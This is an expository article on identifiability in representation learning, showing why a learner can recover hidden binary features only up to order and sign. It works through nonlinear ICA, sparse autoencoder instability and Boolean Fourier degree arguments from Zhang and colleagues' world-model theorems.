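# Can a learner recover the true hidden features? Identifiability up to order and sign

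## What it means to recover hidden features

In statistics and machine learning, a hidden variable (or latent) is an unobserved quantity that helps generate the data. For example, the pixel values in a photograph depend on facts about the scene, such as what stood in front of the camera and how dark it was. A model trained on photographs receives the pixel values but not these facts, and it computes internal features of its own. Those features may represent the same facts in a different form, or they may be something else that works equally well. Identifiability theory looks for conditions under which the data determine which is true.

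The question is older than deep learning. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) traces it to factor analysis, a method that explains many measured quantities as weighted sums of unobserved factors. Users of the method could rotate the fitted factors into different ones that explained the measurements exactly as well, which is called "factor rotation". If they had already given meanings to the first set, the measurements gave them no reason to prefer it to the second. People who assign meanings to the internals of neural networks now face the same problem.

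### A scene with three hidden bits

In a toy world, three yes/no facts determine every image. The first, z1, is +1 if an animal is present and -1 if not; z2 is +1 outdoors and -1 indoors; and z3 is +1 at night and -1 by day. The hidden vector z = (z1, z2, z3) therefore has eight possible settings. A function ψ turns each setting into an image, x = ψ(z). *An Empirically Grounded Identifiability Theory Will Accelerate Self-Supervised Learning Research* (Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025) compares such a function to a virtual "renderer" that takes the ingredients of a scene and returns the picture. We assume that ψ is invertible, so no two settings give the same image. The toy world ignores the many other ways in which real photographs vary.

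A representation is a function Φ from the image x to the features a model computes, here three values of +1 or -1. A task is a function from the image to a number. Because the image determines z, every task is also a function of z. For example, the task "Is there an animal?" returns z1. The task "Should the camera fire its flash?" depends on z2 and z3, since the answer is yes indoors or at night. The model solves a task by applying a second function g to its features, which gives the answer g(Φ(x)).

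*When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) uses this set-up and defines recovery relative to a class of transformations. Φ recovers the hidden variables up to that class if it contains a transformation T such that Φ(x) = T(z) for every setting z that can occur. The same T must work for all of these settings. For example, a feature that tracks animals in daytime images and the outdoors in nighttime images does not recover either fact up to a renaming, however accurate it is on each half of the images.

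Identifiability is a stronger requirement because it concerns every solution, not just the one a particular training run found. The hidden variables are identifiable up to a class if all solutions that meet the stated criteria recover them up to that class. Similarly, the classical definition in statistics requires that different parameters always produce different distributions of data. Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate this with coins. If the unknown is the probability of heads, enough flips reveal it. Suppose instead that a computer simulates the coin by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads when the number is positive. The chance of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a deviation of 2 gives heads about 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 10 with a deviation of 20. More flips or a better estimation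 method can't distinguish these two cases, because the model gives both the same distribution of data.

### From any relabelling to exact recovery

A claim to have recovered hidden features means little unless it specifies how the recovered features may differ from the true ones. Four classes of allowed differences matter here, ordered from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| What may separate the features from the true bits | Cases for three bits |
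|---|---|
| Any relabelling of the eight settings | 8! = 40,320 |
| Any invertible linear mixing | Infinitely many, if features may take any real value |
| A signed permutation: reorder the bits, flip any signs | 2^3 × 3! = 48 |
| Nothing (exact recovery) | 1 |

A relabelling is any one-to-one map from the eight settings to themselves. It preserves all the information in z but guarantees almost nothing else. For example, under T(z) = (z1, z1z2, z3), the second feature is +1 when the scene has an animal and is outdoors, or has no animal and is indoors. Multiplying the first two features still reveals whether the scene is outdoors, but a person who inspected the second feature alone would struggle to say what it stood for.

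Under linear mixing, a feature might equal 0.8z1 + 0.6z2. Each original bit is still a weighted sum of the features, which is often good enough for prediction, but an individual feature need not correspond to an individual fact. If the features must themselves be bits, this level is the same as the next one. Suppose a weighted sum of z1, z2 and z3 always equals +1 or -1. Flipping one bit changes the sum by twice that bit's weight, so every weight is 0, +1 or -1. If two weights were non-zero, flipping both bits could change the sum by 4, but the sum can change by at most 2. Exactly one weight is therefore non-zero, and the feature is a true bit or its negation.

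The usual goal is to recover the hidden features up to a signed permutation, because the data cannot determine their order or sign. If we swap the first two hidden bits and make the renderer read them in the opposite order, every image stays the same. The images also stay the same if we replace "night" with "day" and make the renderer treat +1 as daylight. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that, in the linear case, the model does not define an order for its components. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) illustrate the sign ambiguity with an object's horizontal position, which can be measured from left to right or from right to left. Someone who already knew that animals appear in a tenth of all scenes could use that figure to identify the animal feature, but that knowledge comes from outside the data. Not recovering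 the order or sign matters little, because a person can look at a few images on which a feature is +1 and name it.

The gap between the first and third levels is much larger than the table may suggest. With three bits, one relabelling in 840 is a signed permutation. With four bits, there are about 21 trillion relabellings and 384 signed permutations, or one in 54 billion. Claiming that a model's features contain all the information in the hidden variables is therefore very different from claiming that they are the hidden variables. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) points out that any score of recovery also presupposes one class of relabellings or another.

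### Why a good fit cannot choose

Suppose that all eight settings are equally likely and that a model reproduces the images perfectly. Any of the 40,320 relabellings T then gives a model that produces the same images with the same frequencies. Its hidden vector is z' = T(z), and its renderer first undoes T and then applies ψ. The tasks do not distinguish the two models either, because the function g can also undo T. For example, "is it outdoors?" can be answered without error by reading z2 from the true bits or by multiplying the first two of the features (z1, z1z2, z3).

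Requiring the hidden variables to be statistically independent can exclude the odd solutions when the bits are lopsided, but not when they are fair. If the true bits are fair and independent, then z1, z1z2 and z3 are also fair and independent, so they meet the requirement too. But if 70% of scenes are outdoors, whether or not they contain an animal, then z1z2 is +1 in 70% of the scenes with an animal and 30% of those without. It therefore depends on z1, and the requirement excludes this solution.

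Independent component analysis (ICA) is the search for statistically independent sources behind mixed signals. When the sources vary continuously and the mixing function is unrestricted, this search cannot single out the true sources. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* that there is always "an infinity of solutions", and published a fuller journal article in 1999. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) restates the result for modern generative models.

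1. Find an invertible function g that turns z into independent Gaussian variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Rotate the result with an orthogonal matrix M.
3. Map back with the inverse of g, which gives z' = g⁻¹(M g(z)).

The first step can be done with a percentile method that Georges Darmois published in the early 1950s. For example, height and weight are related, but if we replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height, the percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height. It is therefore independent of height, and height and the percentile together still determine weight. One more change of scale makes each variable Gaussian. With more variables, we replace each new one with its percentile among cases that match on all the earlier ones.

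The second step works because the density of d independent standard Gaussians at a point v, (2π)^(-d/2) exp(-‖v‖²/2), depends only on the distance ‖v‖ from the origin. Rotation preserves this distance, so the rotated variables have the same distribution as the originals. For example, rotating two variables u1 and u2 by 45 degrees gives (u1 + u2)/√2 and (u1 - u2)/√2, which are again independent standard Gaussians, though each mixes the two originals in equal parts. Mapping back then gives variables with the original distribution of z but scrambled values. A renderer that first reverses the scrambling produces the same images as before, with the same probabilities.

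The percentile trick can start from any variable, so any observed variable could count as an independent component, which *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls an "absurd case". For example, the brightness of one pixel would count as a hidden cause of the image.

A positive result might be possible where the theorem's assumptions don't hold. The theorem assumes an essentially unrestricted renderer and data points drawn independently from one fixed distribution. If the mixing is instead linear and the sources are independent and non-Gaussian, Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof that only the sources' order, scale and sign remain undetermined. The theorem's construction also needs continuous quantities, because a function of a single bit takes at most two values and so cannot follow a bell curve. Zhang and colleagues warn that switching to bits does not remove the problem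 by itself, and the relabellings above confirm this. But bits provide a convenient way to measure how complicated a function is. Zhang and colleagues prove that only order and sign remain undetermined if the learner prefers simple functions and the tasks tend to be simple functions of z.

### Agreement between runs is not truth

The word "identifiable" is often used for two claims. One is that every training run arrives at the same features, and the other is that those features are the ones that generated the data. Nelson and colleagues call the first statistical identifiability and the second structural identifiability. Reizinger and colleagues make nearly the same distinction with the words "relative" and "absolute". Both claims allow features to differ by a stated class of changes, and Nelson and colleagues also allow a small error ε. In their definitions, statistical identifiability requires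 any two best-fitting solutions to lie within ε of each other after some permitted change. Structural identifiability requires every best-fitting solution to lie within ε of the true variables, again after a permitted change.

If two runs each recover a signed permutation of z, their features are also signed permutations of each other, because undoing the first permutation and applying the second gives another signed permutation. But runs can agree without recovering the true features. For example, a learner's architecture or training tasks could make it always learn (z1, z1z2, z3). A hundred runs would then agree perfectly, and all of them would have the wrong second feature. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variation, is a less artificial example. It returns the same directions every time on the same data (ties aside), but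 it cannot return the true directions if they are not perpendicular.

Comparing runs can show that a learner failed to recover the full set of hidden variables up to order and sign, but it can't confirm success. If two runs' features differ by more than order and sign, at least one run failed. If they match, both runs may still have made the same error.

The assumptions behind the theorems differ accordingly. Nelson and colleagues build on a result of Roeder and colleagues (2021) about models that predict the next word. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, two such models have the same features in the layer just before the output, up to a linear map. The result assumes little about the process that produced the text, so it doesn't establish whether the shared features match anything in that process. To prove that the features of autoencoders (networks that compress their input and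 rebuild it) match the true ones, Nelson and colleagues have to assume independent, non-Gaussian hidden variables, a renderer that distorts distances only slightly, and perfect reconstruction. Nobody can check the first two on ordinary data without access to the hidden variables.

How well two models agree depends on whether we compare their individual features or the spaces those features form. Nelson and colleagues compared two separately trained copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier. After the best reordering of features, the average mismatch was 38% of the diameter of the feature space. The best rotation reduced it to 21%, and the best linear map to 17.5%. Some drop was expected, since a broader class of maps can never fit worse, but the size of this drop suggests that the copies' feature spaces match much more closely than their individual features do.

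### Features, directions and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network computes, ask the same question about language models. For each piece of text, a layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers usually use "feature" to mean a property of the input that the network represents in these activations, such as "this text is in French". A feature is a linear direction if a fixed weighted sum of the activations tracks it. Researchers look for directions instead of reading activations one at a time because they generally think a single activation often responds to several unrelated properties.

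A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model that finds such directions. It learns a large dictionary of them and rebuilds each list of activations as a weighted sum of the directions, with almost all the weights equal to zero. Researchers hope that each direction in the dictionary stands for one property that a person can recognise. Papers on sparse autoencoders call the learned directions "latents", but in identifiability theory the latents are the true variables that the learner is trying to find.

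Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, formalize the connection by treating activations as the observed data and concepts as the hidden variables. They give a small example of how recovery can fail when the renderer is random. Each observation is u or v with equal probability. In the first account, concept a occurs with probability 3/4 and produces u two-thirds of the time and v otherwise, while concept b occurs the rest of the time and always produces v. In the second account, concepts c and d are equally common, c always produces u, and d always produces v. Both accounts give the same distribution of observations. But when v is observed, a and b are equally likely under the first account, while d is certain under the second, so renaming the concepts cannot make the two accounts match.

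In a language model, it is also less clear what "true" means. The true features could be the facts about the world that produced the text or the quantities the network itself uses, and these may differ. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) questions whether any set of true factors is privileged. It argues that a feature is meaningful if manipulating it produces predictable, repeatable changes. This is a reasonable standard when nobody can access the network's ground truth. But meeting it is different from recovering the true features, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

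The one-sided test already applies to sparse autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained them on the same activations from the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. With a dictionary of about 131,000 entries, only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. At most one of those dictionaries can be the complete list of true features, though each might still hold a different part of a longer list. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tests autoencoders on synthetic data, where the true features are known. When a group of features spanned only a few dimensions, the autoencoders found that space, but their entries did not match the individual features.

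## Writing a task as a polynomial in the hidden bits

A model can solve every task after any relabelling, but some tasks may take more work. For example, the model may have to multiply two features to find out whether a scene is outdoors. To prove that a learner will prefer the true bits, we need a number that measures this extra work for any task. Zhang and colleagues use the degree of the task's Fourier expansion, also known as its Walsh expansion. The expansion is a polynomial in the bits, with no sines or cosines, and we can work it out with a table and some averages.

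### Parities and coefficients

The expansion is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of chosen sets of bits. Two bits have four parities: z1, z2, z1z2 and the constant 1, which is the product of no bits. With d bits there are 2^d parities, one for each subset S, and we write χ_S(z) for the product of the bits in S. We never need squares or higher powers, because each bit is +1 or -1 and so its square is 1.

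A parity is +1 if an even number of its bits are -1, and -1 otherwise. If we write 0 for +1 and 1 for -1, multiplying bits is the same as taking their exclusive or (XOR).

To compare two functions f and g, we multiply their values at each setting of the bits and average the results, counting all 2^d settings equally:

⟨f, g⟩ = 2^(-d) Σ_z f(z) g(z)

If both functions take only the values +1 and -1, this is the share of settings on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. Comparing a parity with itself gives 1, and comparing two different parities χ_S and χ_T gives 0. When we multiply χ_S by χ_T, any bit that appears in both is squared and becomes 1, which leaves the product of the bits that appear in only one of them. Since S and T differ, at least one bit remains. Flipping any one of the remaining bits pairs each setting where the product is +1 with a setting where it is -1,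 so the average is 0.

The parities are therefore orthonormal, meaning that they are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. Perpendicular functions can't be weighted sums of one another. A function on 2^d settings is just a list of 2^d numbers, so 2^d such parities are exactly enough to build every function. Each function, whether its values are ±1 or any other real numbers, has one and only one expansion:

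f(z) = Σ_S f̂(S) χ_S(z)

f̂(S) is the coefficient of the parity χ_S. If we multiply both sides of the expansion by χ_S(z) and average over all settings of z, every other term on the right vanishes, so f̂(S) is the average of f(z)χ_S(z).

### An expansion by hand

One example is the task "Is there an animal, or is the scene outdoors, or both?" The answer is the larger of the two bits, max(z1, z2).

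| z1 | z2 | z1z2 | max(z1, z2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | -1 | -1 | +1 |
| -1 | +1 | -1 | +1 |
| -1 | -1 | +1 | -1 |

To find each coefficient, we multiply the last column by the column for the parity and take the average.

- Constant: (1 + 1 + 1 - 1)/4 = 1/2
- z1: (1 + 1 - 1 + 1)/4 = 1/2
- z2: (1 - 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1/2
- z1z2: (1 - 1 - 1 - 1)/4 = -1/2

This gives

max(z1, z2) = 1/2 + z1/2 + z2/2 - z1z2/2.

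When both bits are -1, for example, the right-hand side is 1/2 - 1/2 - 1/2 - 1/2 = -1, as it should be. O'Donnell's textbook (2021) opens with the same example, but uses -1 for "true", so max means "and" instead of "or".

O'Donnell also derives the polynomial by interpolation. The product (1 - z1)/2 × (1 - z2)/2 equals 1 when both bits are -1 and 0 otherwise. Since max(z1, z2) is -1 when both bits are -1 and +1 otherwise, it equals 1 minus twice this product, and multiplying out gives the same four terms. The camera should fire its flash indoors or at night, so the answer to that task is max(-z2, z3), and substituting these into the polynomial for max gives 1/2 - z2/2 + z3/2 + z2z3/2.

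The squares of the four coefficients of max add up to 1. This is true of every function f with values ±1, because the sum of the squared coefficients equals the average of f² (Parseval's theorem), and f² is always 1. We can therefore think of the squared coefficients of a ±1 task as one unit of weight divided among the parities.

### Degree

The degree of a function is the number of bits in the largest parity with a nonzero coefficient. "Is there an animal?" has degree 1 and max(z1, z2) has degree 2. The majority vote of three bits equals (z1 + z2 + z3 - z1z2z3)/2, so it has degree 3.

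A function can depend on many bits and still have low degree. For example, the number of yes answers among the three facts is (3 + z1 + z2 + z3)/2, which uses all three bits but has degree 1. A feature that tracks animals by day and the outdoors at night also uses all three. It equals z1(1 - z3)/2 + z2(1 + z3)/2, or z1/2 + z2/2 - z1z3/2 + z2z3/2, so it has degree 2. According to O'Donnell's textbook, a function has degree at most k if and only if it is a weighted sum of functions that each depend on at most k bits. The degree therefore measures interactions between bits, as the largest number of bits multiplied together in any one term.

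Degree also ignores the size of a coefficient. The function z1 + 0.001z1z2z3 has degree 3, even though it is almost the same as z1. This can't happen to the same extent in a function whose values are ±1, because if its degree is k, its coefficients are all multiples of 2^(1-k). Real-valued functions have no such restriction. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, instead call a function concentrated if parities of k or more bits carry at most a small share of its weight. This criterion tolerates small high-degree terms, and is probably closer to what anyone could measure in a trained network.

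Low-degree functions are rare. If we choose each value of a ±1 function by a coin flip, every parity receives the same weight on average. With ten bits, the constant and the ten single bits are only 11 of the 1,024 parities, so they get about 1% of the weight. Most parities contain about half of the bits. *Low-Degree Fourier Threshold for Random Boolean Functions* (Chen, 2026) shows that when p is large, almost every ±1 function of p bits has exactly the same coefficients as some other ±1 function up to a degree just below p/2, so those coefficients don't identify the function. If real tasks have low degree in the hidden bits, they have a property that few functions share.

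The averages above count every setting equally to calculate the coefficients, however often each setting really occurs. Suppose that 70% of scenes are outdoors. If we weighted the settings by their real frequencies, z2 would average 0.4 instead of 0, and the parities would no longer be perpendicular. The polynomial would not change, because the function's values at the eight settings determine it.

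A task's degree can be ambiguous if some settings of the hidden bits never occur. Suppose that animals never appear indoors. Then (1 + z1)(1 - z2) is 0 in every scene, so z1z2 = 1 + z1 - z2. The left side has degree 2 and the right side has degree 1, but they are equal in every scene. From here on, we assume that every setting is possible, so each task has a unique degree.

### Changing the variables changes the degree

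We now replace the true bits with w1 = z1 and w2 = z1z2. We can recover z2 from the new bits, because w1w2 = z1 × z1z2 = z2. Substituting z1 = w1 and z2 = w1w2 into the expansions gives the degree of each task in the new bits.

| Task | In z | Degree | In w | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an animal? | z1 | 1 | w1 | 1 |
| Is it outdoors? | z2 | 1 | w1w2 | 2 |
| Do the two questions have the same answer? | z1z2 | 2 | w2 | 1 |
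| Is the answer to either of them yes? | 1/2 + z1/2 + z2/2 - z1z2/2 | 2 | 1/2 + w1/2 - w2/2 + w1w2/2 | 2 |

The second task becomes harder and the third becomes easier by the same amount. Nothing in the table marks z rather than w as the true variables, since someone who started from w would call z2 the combination. A preference for low degree can therefore favour z over w only if tasks like the second are more common than tasks like the third.

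A signed permutation, in contrast, never changes the degree of any task. If we reorder the bits and flip some signs, a parity of k bits becomes plus or minus another parity of k bits. Degree therefore can't be used to recover the order or signs of the bits. The remaining question is whether it can rule out every other transformation.

### A feature of degree 1 is a single bit

The proof depends on a lemma. If a function of d bits takes only the values +1 and -1 and has degree 1, it must be one of the bits or the negation of one.

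We showed earlier that a weighted sum of bits is always ±1 only if exactly one weight is non-zero. A function of degree 1 may also contain a constant, so we need one more step. We write the function as f(z) = a0 + a1z1 + ... + adzd.

1. As before, flipping the bit zi moves the sum by 2|ai|, which must be 0 or 2, so ai is 0, +1 or -1.
2. Because f has degree 1, at least one of the weights a1, ..., ad isn't 0. That weight is +1 or -1, and its square is 1.
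3. The squares of all the coefficients add up to 1, so one coefficient has used up the whole amount. All the others, including the constant a0, are 0.

Kindler (2008), in *Harmonic Analysis of Boolean Functions, and applications in CS*, uses the same two facts in a different order. Because the squares add up to 1, the second-largest weight on any bit is at most 1/√2 in size. Flipping that bit changes the sum by at most √2, which is too little to go from +1 to -1. The sum therefore can't change at all, so the weight is 0.

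The lemma requires the values to be ±1. The count of yes answers, which mixes three bits, and the feature 0.8z1 + 0.6z2, which mixes two, both have degree 1. If a model's features can take any real value, requiring low degree doesn't rule out any linear mixture of the bits.

A ±1 function of degree 2 or higher can depend on more bits than its degree. For example, the feature that switches between animals and the outdoors has degree 2 but depends on three bits.

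The features of a trained network will rarely have degree exactly 1, but the lemma still holds approximately when the error is small. *18.218 Topics in Combinatorics Spring 2021* (Minzer, 2021) presents this version, known as the FKN theorem after Friedgut, Kalai and Naor. If a ±1 function has all but a fraction ε of its weight on single bits, it differs from some bit or its negation on at most a constant times ε of the settings. The majority of three bits has a large error, with a quarter of its weight on z1z2z3, and it disagrees with each of its bits on a quarter of the settings.

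A relabelling T has d outputs, each a ±1 function of the true bits. If every output has degree 1, then by the lemma each is a true bit or its negation. Two outputs can't use the same bit, because one would then determine the other and T could not reach all 2^d settings. The d outputs therefore use each of the d bits once, so T is a signed permutation. Conversely, every signed permutation has outputs of degree 1.

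Zhang and colleagues define the degree of a function with several outputs as the sum of the outputs' degrees. Each output of a relabelling must be +1 on exactly half of the settings, so none is constant and each has degree at least 1. The total is therefore at least d, and only the signed permutations have a total of exactly d.

### All 24 relabellings of two bits

With two bits, we can check this by listing every case. There are 16 functions of two bits with values ±1:

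- 2 constants, of degree 0
- 4 single bits and their negations (z1, -z1, z2 and -z2), of degree 1
- 2 signed copies of z1z2, of degree 2
- 8 functions that take one value at three settings and the other value at the fourth, such as max, also of degree 2

Each output of a relabelling must be +1 at two settings and -1 at the other two. Only six of the functions do this: ±z1, ±z2 and ±z1z2. Any of the six can be the first output. The second can be any except the first and its negation, which leaves four. Each resulting pair reaches all four settings, so there are 6 × 4 = 24 relabellings, which matches 4!.

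Eight of the 24 are signed permutations, which output z1 and z2 up to order and sign and have total degree 2. The other 16 output z1z2 and one of the single bits, up to order and sign, so their total degree is 3. With two bits, then, a learner can go wrong only by learning whether the two facts match instead of one of the facts.

Three bits allow more complicated mistakes, because only 14 of the 70 functions that equal +1 at exactly four of the eight settings are signed parities. For example, a relabelling could leave daytime scenes alone and swap z1 with z2 at night. Its first output is the switching feature from before, its second is the same feature with z1 and z2 exchanged, and its third is z3. The total degree is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, compared with 3 for a signed permutation.

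### Why degree modulo 2 would not be enough

Each hidden bit zi equals (-1)^bi, where bi is 0 when zi is +1 and 1 when zi is -1. We can then write any ±1 task as (-1)^p(b), where p is a polynomial with coefficients 0 and 1 and addition modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. The task's degree modulo 2 is the largest number of bits multiplied together in any term of p.

| Task | Polynomial p | Degree modulo 2 | Fourier degree |
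|---|---|---|---|
| z2 | b2 | 1 | 1 |
| z1z2 | b1 + b2 | 1 | 2 |
| z1z2z3 | b1 + b2 + b3 | 1 | 3 |
| max(z1, z2) | b1b2 | 2 | 2 |
| Majority of three | b1b2 + b1b3 + b2b3 | 2 | 3 |

O'Donnell's lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) state that the degree modulo 2 of a ±1 function is never larger than its Fourier degree. The parity of all d bits has the largest possible gap, with Fourier degree d and degree 1 modulo 2.

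Degree modulo 2 can't distinguish z from w. In the new notation, the change of variables is c1 = b1 and c2 = b1 + b2, so b2 = c1 + c2. The polynomial for "Is it outdoors?" changes from b2 to c1 + c2, which still has degree 1. The polynomial for max changes from b1b2 to c1(c1 + c2) = c1 + c1c2, which still has degree 2.

Every invertible XOR change of basis, in which each new bit is the XOR of some of the old ones, possibly negated, also leaves the degree unchanged. To rewrite a task, we replace each old bit with a sum of new bits and perhaps a constant 1. A product of k such sums contains no term with more than k bits, so the degree can't rise. It can't fall either, because changing back would then have to raise it, and changing back is a substitution of the same kind.

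For three bits, this leaves 1,344 possible relabellings. The first new bit can be the XOR of any non-empty set of old bits, which gives 7 choices. The second can be any of these except the first, which gives 6. The third must also differ from the XOR of the first two, which leaves 4. Each of the three can be negated or not, which adds a factor of 2³ = 8, and 7 × 6 × 4 × 8 = 1,344. These are exactly the relabellings whose outputs all have degree 1 modulo 2.

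| Hidden bits | All relabellings | Invertible XOR changes | Signed permutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 24 | 8 |
| 3 | 40,320 | 1,344 | 48 |
| 4 | About 21 trillion | 322,560 | 384 |

A learner that favoured low degree modulo 2 could at best recover the hidden bits up to one of these changes. With two bits, this would rule out no relabellings. With three, it would rule out the relabelling that swaps two facts at night, but the remaining solutions would outnumber the signed permutations by 28 to 1. With four, the ratio would be 840 to 1.

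Fourier degree singles out the individual bits because it depends on how many bits are multiplied together, not on how many products are added. Modulo 2, XOR is addition, so combining bits by XOR doesn't raise the degree. Neither measure is correct in general. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a function with nearly all its weight at high degree may still be "perfectly simple from another point of view". A learner that favours functions that are simple in another basis may therefore favour different features, even when it trains on the same tasks.

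## Proving that only order and sign are left open

Replacing z2 with z1z2 makes some tasks harder and others easier, so a preference for low degree favours the true bits only if the tasks that become harder are more common. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They assign a penalty to every way of solving all the tasks in a set, assume that the learner finds the solution with the smallest penalty, and work out which features it uses.

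### What a solution costs

A learner receives only the image, so the cost must include the work of computing features from it. Zhang and colleagues treat the image as a list of bits too, x1, ..., xm, because computers store everything as bits. The image has at least as many bits as the scene has hidden bits (m ≥ d).

A realization of a task is a function, or a chain of functions, that gives the right answer on every possible image. A direct realization goes from the image to the answer in one step. The alternative is to compute d features Φ1(x), ..., Φd(x), each +1 or -1, and then apply a function g to them. The cost of a realization is the sum of the degrees of all the functions in it. If n tasks share the same features, the learner pays for the features only once:

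cost = deg(Φ1) + ... + deg(Φd) + deg(g1) + ... + deg(gn)

For example, suppose an image of our three-bit scene consists of the bits x1 = z1, x2 = z1z2 and x3 = z1z2z3. Zhang and colleagues build the first three image bits in their experiments this way. The true bits are then z1 = x1, z2 = x1x2 and z3 = x2x3, so their degrees add up to 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. The table compares the degree of four tasks in the image bits and in the true bits.

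| Task | In the image bits | Degree | In the true bits | Degree | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it night? | x2x3 | 2 | z3 | 1 | 1 |
| How many of the three facts are true? | (3 + x1 + x1x2 + x2x3)/2 | 2 | (3 + z1 + z2 + z3)/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Should the flash fire? | (1 - x1x2 + x2x3 + x1x3)/2 | 2 | (1 - z2 + z3 + z2z3)/2 | 2 | 0 |
| Do "animal" and "outdoors" have the same answer? | x2 | 1 | z1z2 | 2 | -1 |

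Zhang and colleagues call the reduction in degree the conditional degree of the task given the features. It is the degree of the best direct solution minus the degree of the function that solves the task from the features.

If the image has more bits than the scene, many patterns of image bits never occur. Several polynomials then give the right answer on every possible image, and the best direct solution is one with the lowest degree. This degree is at most d, however many bits the image has. Any d + 1 image bits have 2^(d+1) patterns, but only 2^d images exist, so at least one pattern c never occurs. The product of the factors (1 + c_i x_i) over these bits is then 0 on every image, because at least one factor is 0. Multiplying it out lets us replace the product of all d + 1 bits with a sum of smaller products. We can repeat this until no product has more than d bits. Each feature therefore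 has degree at most d, and the degrees of all d features add up to at most d².

### One task never justifies shared features

By Theorem 4.1, the degree of the best direct solution to a single task is never more than the combined degrees of the features and g in a solution that goes through features. Substituting the features into g turns each term into a product of some of the features. The degree of a product is at most the sum of the degrees of its factors, so the whole expression has degree at most deg(Φ1) + ... + deg(Φd). The best direct solution has no higher degree than this, while the combined degrees also include the degree of g. Unless the task is constant, g has degree at least 1, so the direct solution's degree is strictly lower.

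In the example, answering "is it night?" directly costs 2, while computing all three true bits first and then reading off z3 costs 5 + 1 = 6. A blog post about the paper, *What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?*, compares this to someone who only ever has to solve equations of the form x³ = a and so would take cube roots rather than derive the general formula for cubics.

### Many tasks can

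With many tasks, the learner has to learn the features only once, and reusing them can reduce what it needs for every task. Learning the features requires at most d², so sharing them requires less in total than solving each task directly whenever the reductions add up to more than d² (Theorem 4.3).

The bound is conservative. With three hidden bits it requires total savings of more than 9, but the true bits in the example have a total degree of only 5. Six tasks that each save 1 are enough, because the total degree is 12 when the tasks are computed directly from the image and 6 + 5 = 11 when they are computed through the features. Many tasks save 1, since any weighted sum of the hidden bits that includes z2 or z3 has degree 2 in the image and degree 1 in the true bits. Tasks with negative savings, such as the last one in the table, reduce the total savings.

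Learning features does not simplify every large set of tasks. Reproducing the image amounts to m tasks, one for each image bit, and each already has degree 1, so no features can lower that degree. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reconstructing the input is often a poor way to learn features. They expect a model to learn better ones by filling in missing parts of an image, but their experiments don't compare the two methods.

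Theorem 4.3 explains why a learner would compute features at all, but not which ones. The features (z1, z1z2, z3) could also produce large savings on a suitable set of tasks.

### Uniformly random tasks leave every relabelling tied

Suppose the learner's features are w = T(z) for some relabelling T. To solve a task, the learner must rewrite the task's function in terms of w instead of z. The features add at most d²/n per task to the learner's complexity, where n is the number of tasks. This shrinks to 0 as n grows, so only the average degree of the rewritten tasks then matters.

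By Theorem 4.4, this average is the same for every relabelling if we draw the tasks uniformly from all functions of the hidden bits. A function assigns a value to each setting of those bits, and a relabelling only changes which setting receives which value. If we list all the functions and rewrite each one in terms of w, we get the same list in a different order.

We can check this with the 16 functions of two bits that take values ±1, whose degrees add up to 24. If we rewrite them in terms of w1 = z1 and w2 = z1z2, the functions ±z2 go from degree 1 to degree 2, ±z1z2 go from degree 2 to degree 1, and the other twelve keep their degrees, so the total is still 24.

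Tasks may take any real value, so the full list of functions is infinite and has no uniform distribution. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by noting that a computer can store only finitely many values. We can therefore fix a finite set of allowed values that includes +1 and -1, and list every function that takes only those values. A relabelling still only reorders the list.

Zhang and colleagues call this a "no free lunch" theorem for representations, after David Wolpert's 1996 result that all learning methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. Theorem 4.4 shows that if the tasks are a uniform sample of all functions, the learner has no basis for choosing the true bits, even with infinitely many tasks. The two conditions for recovery that Zhang and colleagues give in a summary for general readers, a preference for simple solutions and enough tasks, are therefore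 not sufficient.

### Why restricting the degree breaks the tie

Now suppose that we draw tasks only from the functions of degree at most k in the true bits. Call this set F_k. A relabelling reorders the list of all functions, but it may move some functions out of F_k. The key lemma of the proof states that this can only raise the total degree. (It is Lemma E.10 in the final version of the paper and C.10 in an earlier one.)

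1. Rewrite every function in F_k in terms of w. Different functions remain different, so the rewritten set has exactly as many members as F_k.
2. If the rewritten set contains the same polynomials as F_k, the total degree has not changed.
3. If it does not, some of the rewritten functions now have degree k + 1 or more.
4. Because the two sets are the same size, an equal number of polynomials in F_k must be missing from the rewritten set. Each of them has degree k or less.
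5. The rewritten set has therefore exchanged some polynomials of degree at most k for the same number of polynomials of degree at least k + 1, so its total degree is higher.

For example, six functions of two bits take only the values ±1 and have degree at most 1: the constants 1 and -1, ±z1 and ±z2. Their degrees add up to 4. In terms of w, they become 1, -1, ±w1 and ±w1w2. This list contains ±w1w2, of degree 2, instead of ±w2, of degree 1, so the total rises to 6.

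The total stays the same only if the relabelling maps F_k onto itself. For k = 1, the relabelling must then be a signed permutation. According to the published proof, rewriting any non-constant function of degree 1 gives one of the relabelling's outputs or its negative. This is correct if all tasks have values ±1, but Zhang and colleagues allow any real values. For instance, rewriting z1 + z2 gives the sum of two outputs.

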